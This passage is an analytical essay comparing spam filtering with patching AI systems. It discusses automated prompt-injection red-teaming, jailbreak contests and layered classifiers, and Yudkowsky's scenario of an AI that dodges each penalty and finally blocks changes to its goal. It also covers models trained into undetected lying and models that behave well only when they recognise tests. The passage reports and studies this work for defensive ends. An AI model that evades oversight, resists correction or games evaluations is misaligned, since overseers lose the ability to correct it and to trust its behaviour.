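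OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI looks for such attacks before criminals do. The company trained a language model by trial and error to write injections. This attacker tries each idea in a simulator, sees how the agent would reason and act, and revises the injection several times. OpenAI then retrains the agent on the attacks that work and uses them to improve monitoring and other safeguards. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen's retraining procedure is similar, but it stops when the simulated attacker finds nothing new, while OpenAI expects to continue for years.

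OpenAI called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams, not to spam filtering. It was still optimistic that fast updates would reduce the real risk. The announcement gives no attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders cannot check how much the loop achieved.

The Decoder, a news site about AI, criticised the comparison between prompt injection and scams. It argued that people can learn to recognise scams but only the developer can fix an agent, so treating the two alike shifts responsibility onto users. The comparison is fair in one respect, since scammers and people who write injections both change their methods when the old ones stop working.

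The comparison between prompt injection and scams on people leaves out two differences, one that helps attackers and one that helps defenders. All users of an agent rely on much the same model, so an injection that fools one user's agent will probably fool many others. Spammers have the same advantage against a large provider's shared filter, whereas a scammer has to persuade each victim separately. But OpenAI can retrain the agent for everyone at once, which nobody can do with people. It can also have the agent ask for confirmation before making a purchase or sending an email, which limits the damage when an injection succeeds.

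### The argument from spam to AI safety

The record of spam filtering can also support a more general argument about making AI systems safe by fixing their failures one at a time:

1. Operators have been patching spam filters for three decades, and the work has not ended.
2. Developers who fix an AI system's failures also face something that searches for the gaps the fixes leave.
3. Fixing observed failures will therefore not finish the job.

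OpenAI reasons in the same way about prompt injection, but compares it to scams rather than spam. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, makes a much broader claim in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI safety. He does not mention spam, and in his version the AI itself searches for gaps.

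Yudkowsky imagines programmers giving an AI the goal of making people happy. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so they add a penalty for that. It turns to cocaine, and they penalise every listed drug. It then plans to invent an unlisted drug, to build a separate machine that administers heroin, to pay people to do it, and to advertise heroin. The programmers block each plan until the AI behaves well. Later it becomes able to prevent further changes to its goal, and it finds a way that no penalty covers to alter human brains directly.

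After each patch, the AI picks the option most like the forbidden one that the patch doesn't cover, because whatever made the first option attractive usually makes its neighbours attractive too. According to Yudkowsky, this will keep happening under three conditions:

- The system searches for whatever best achieves some goal.
- It has too many options for anyone to list. In noughts and crosses, a designer could forbid the centre square and be sure that no other square was equivalent.
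- The designers cannot state exactly what they want. A chess program doesn't have this problem because the rules define a win.

His real-world evidence is that when a law bans a profitable practice, businesses often adopt a similar one that is barely legal. Spam provides better-documented cases, such as spammers putting their text into pictures once filters could analyse it. But spammers are people who want money, so their behaviour supports the claim about goal-seekers in general but is weak evidence about whether AI systems will be goal-seekers of this kind.

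A commenter whom Yudkowsky addresses as Paul, presumably the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, agreed that a system built to maximise a fixed goal with a list of exceptions looked doomed, so he doubted that sensible developers would build one. Yudkowsky replied that the alternatives Paul had in mind would probably turn out to be maximisers too once somebody worked out the details.

### Does the fault adapt to the fix?

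People use jailbreaks and prompt injections to get past language-model safeguards, and they change their methods when a patch blocks the old ones.

Unlike a person evading a filter, a model that gives a wrong date for a battle gains nothing from the error and doesn't look for another way to make it. After developers correct such a mistake, it may return by accident in a later version, but not in response to the correction. In the convergence theorem's terms, the mistake's sensitivity to the fix is zero, so these fixes can accumulate.

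Training is also a search, so it can produce evasion without an attacker. If developers penalise a model for every false statement that an automatic checker catches, training discourages only the lies the checker catches. If users also rate undetected lies above honest answers, training will favour those lies, even though the model may not intend to evade anything. This satisfies Yudkowsky's first condition, which covers any search, not only one by a scheming AI.

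People disagree about how often training produces hidden faults of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe and pervasive misalignment, in which a model generally pursues aims its developers didn't intend, is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the company's models. This conclusion rests partly on Anthropic's experience with earlier models. The report also says the conclusion could be wrong if a model's abilities and tendencies change suddenly as it grows, or if models recognise safety tests more often than Anthropic believes. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would give developers no failures to fix, much as malware writers revise their programs before release so that scanners detect nothing.

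### What one miss can cost

Spam errors do little harm, happen often and are quickly noticed, but some failures of AI systems would be harmful, rare and slow to be noticed. A filter that stops 99.9% of spam is excellent. If 1,000 people a year tried to get decisive help with a weapon, and a safeguard independently stopped each of them with a probability of 99.9%, the chance that at least one would get through in a year would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

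The theorem of Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues on reactive defence assumes that no single attack is catastrophic, but an attack that gets a language model to help with a biological weapon could be. Even if spam filters have been a success, their record therefore gives little reassurance about the worst misuse of AI.

Sharma and colleagues offer a reason for less pessimism. Making a weapon takes many steps, and an attacker needs correct, detailed help with most of them. Their simplified model assumes a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, about the rate their most successful tester achieved. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps of a ten-step process is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. So a safeguard that fails on more than half of single questions could still stop nearly every attacker. But the calculation treats the steps as independent, and a universal jailbreak that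 works on one question will probably work on the next. That is why Anthropic's testers concentrated on universal jailbreaks.

Rare failures also teach developers little. A large email provider can learn from thousands of reported misses every day, but nobody can wait for real catastrophes to collect examples. Developers therefore pay people to find weaknesses, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in the first contest. Finding no weakness in such a test is limited evidence that none exists. Even if every attempt were an independent trial, finding no universal jailbreak in 198,000 attempts would be compatible with a true rate of about one in 66,000, and attackers with automated tools can make many attempts.

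### Changing the model as well as the filter

A language-model developer controls both the classifier and the model behind it, so it has more ways to close a gap than an email provider, which can change its filter but not the people who read the mail. OpenAI, for example, retrained its agent. Anthropic also gave Mythos 5, a version of its model with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted organisations. Like Britain's chip cards, restricted access doesn't depend on recognising each attack.

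Filters have sometimes been more effective than retraining the model. Sharma and colleagues tested each layer of protection on a sample of prompts from their contest. Without any safety training, the model gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Training it to refuse reduced this to 14%, adding a request classifier to 2%, and adding an answer classifier to 0.5%. The sample favours the classifiers less than it may seem to, because participants had written the prompts to get past classifiers.

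The developer's control over the model also creates a difficulty that email providers don't have. Each new model can usually do more than the last, so the same missed request may do more harm, and old patches have to work on a system that didn't exist when the developers wrote them. In Yudkowsky's story, the penalties work until the AI becomes more capable and gains options the programmers had not considered.

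### The case for continual updating

Most defenders of continual updating accept that it will never end. Anthropic says it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and that it aims to find and fix the serious ones before criminals use them. OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting, but thinks each round makes attacks more expensive. Both companies use several layers of safeguards, so a request that gets past one may fail at another. They also use monitoring, which can catch misuse afterwards.

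The record of spam filtering partly supports them. The filters that Virus Bulletin tested in both 2010 and 2026 missed far less spam in 2026, so a loop that never ends can still greatly reduce the error rate. Operators also don't need to end the loop if they can repair the damage from each miss and respond before many more follow. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off for more than two weeks while it trained a new classifier, an option that email providers hardly have.

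This defence is most convincing for ordinary misuse, such as fraud, where a missed case harms some people and the developer learns from it. It is weaker for failures that cannot be undone, and weakest in Yudkowsky's scenario, where the AI no longer permits corrections. He concedes that even this scenario might end safely if the AI kept checking new plans with its users and never deceived them, but he would not want to rely on that.

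He prefers an AI that takes only approved kinds of action to one that takes any action not yet forbidden. Anthropic's safety margin moves partly in this direction by letting through only requests that look clearly safe, but it also refuses some harmless ones. An email provider could do the same by delivering mail only from senders each user had approved. That would stop nearly all spam, but it would also block every first message from a new customer or a long-lost friend.
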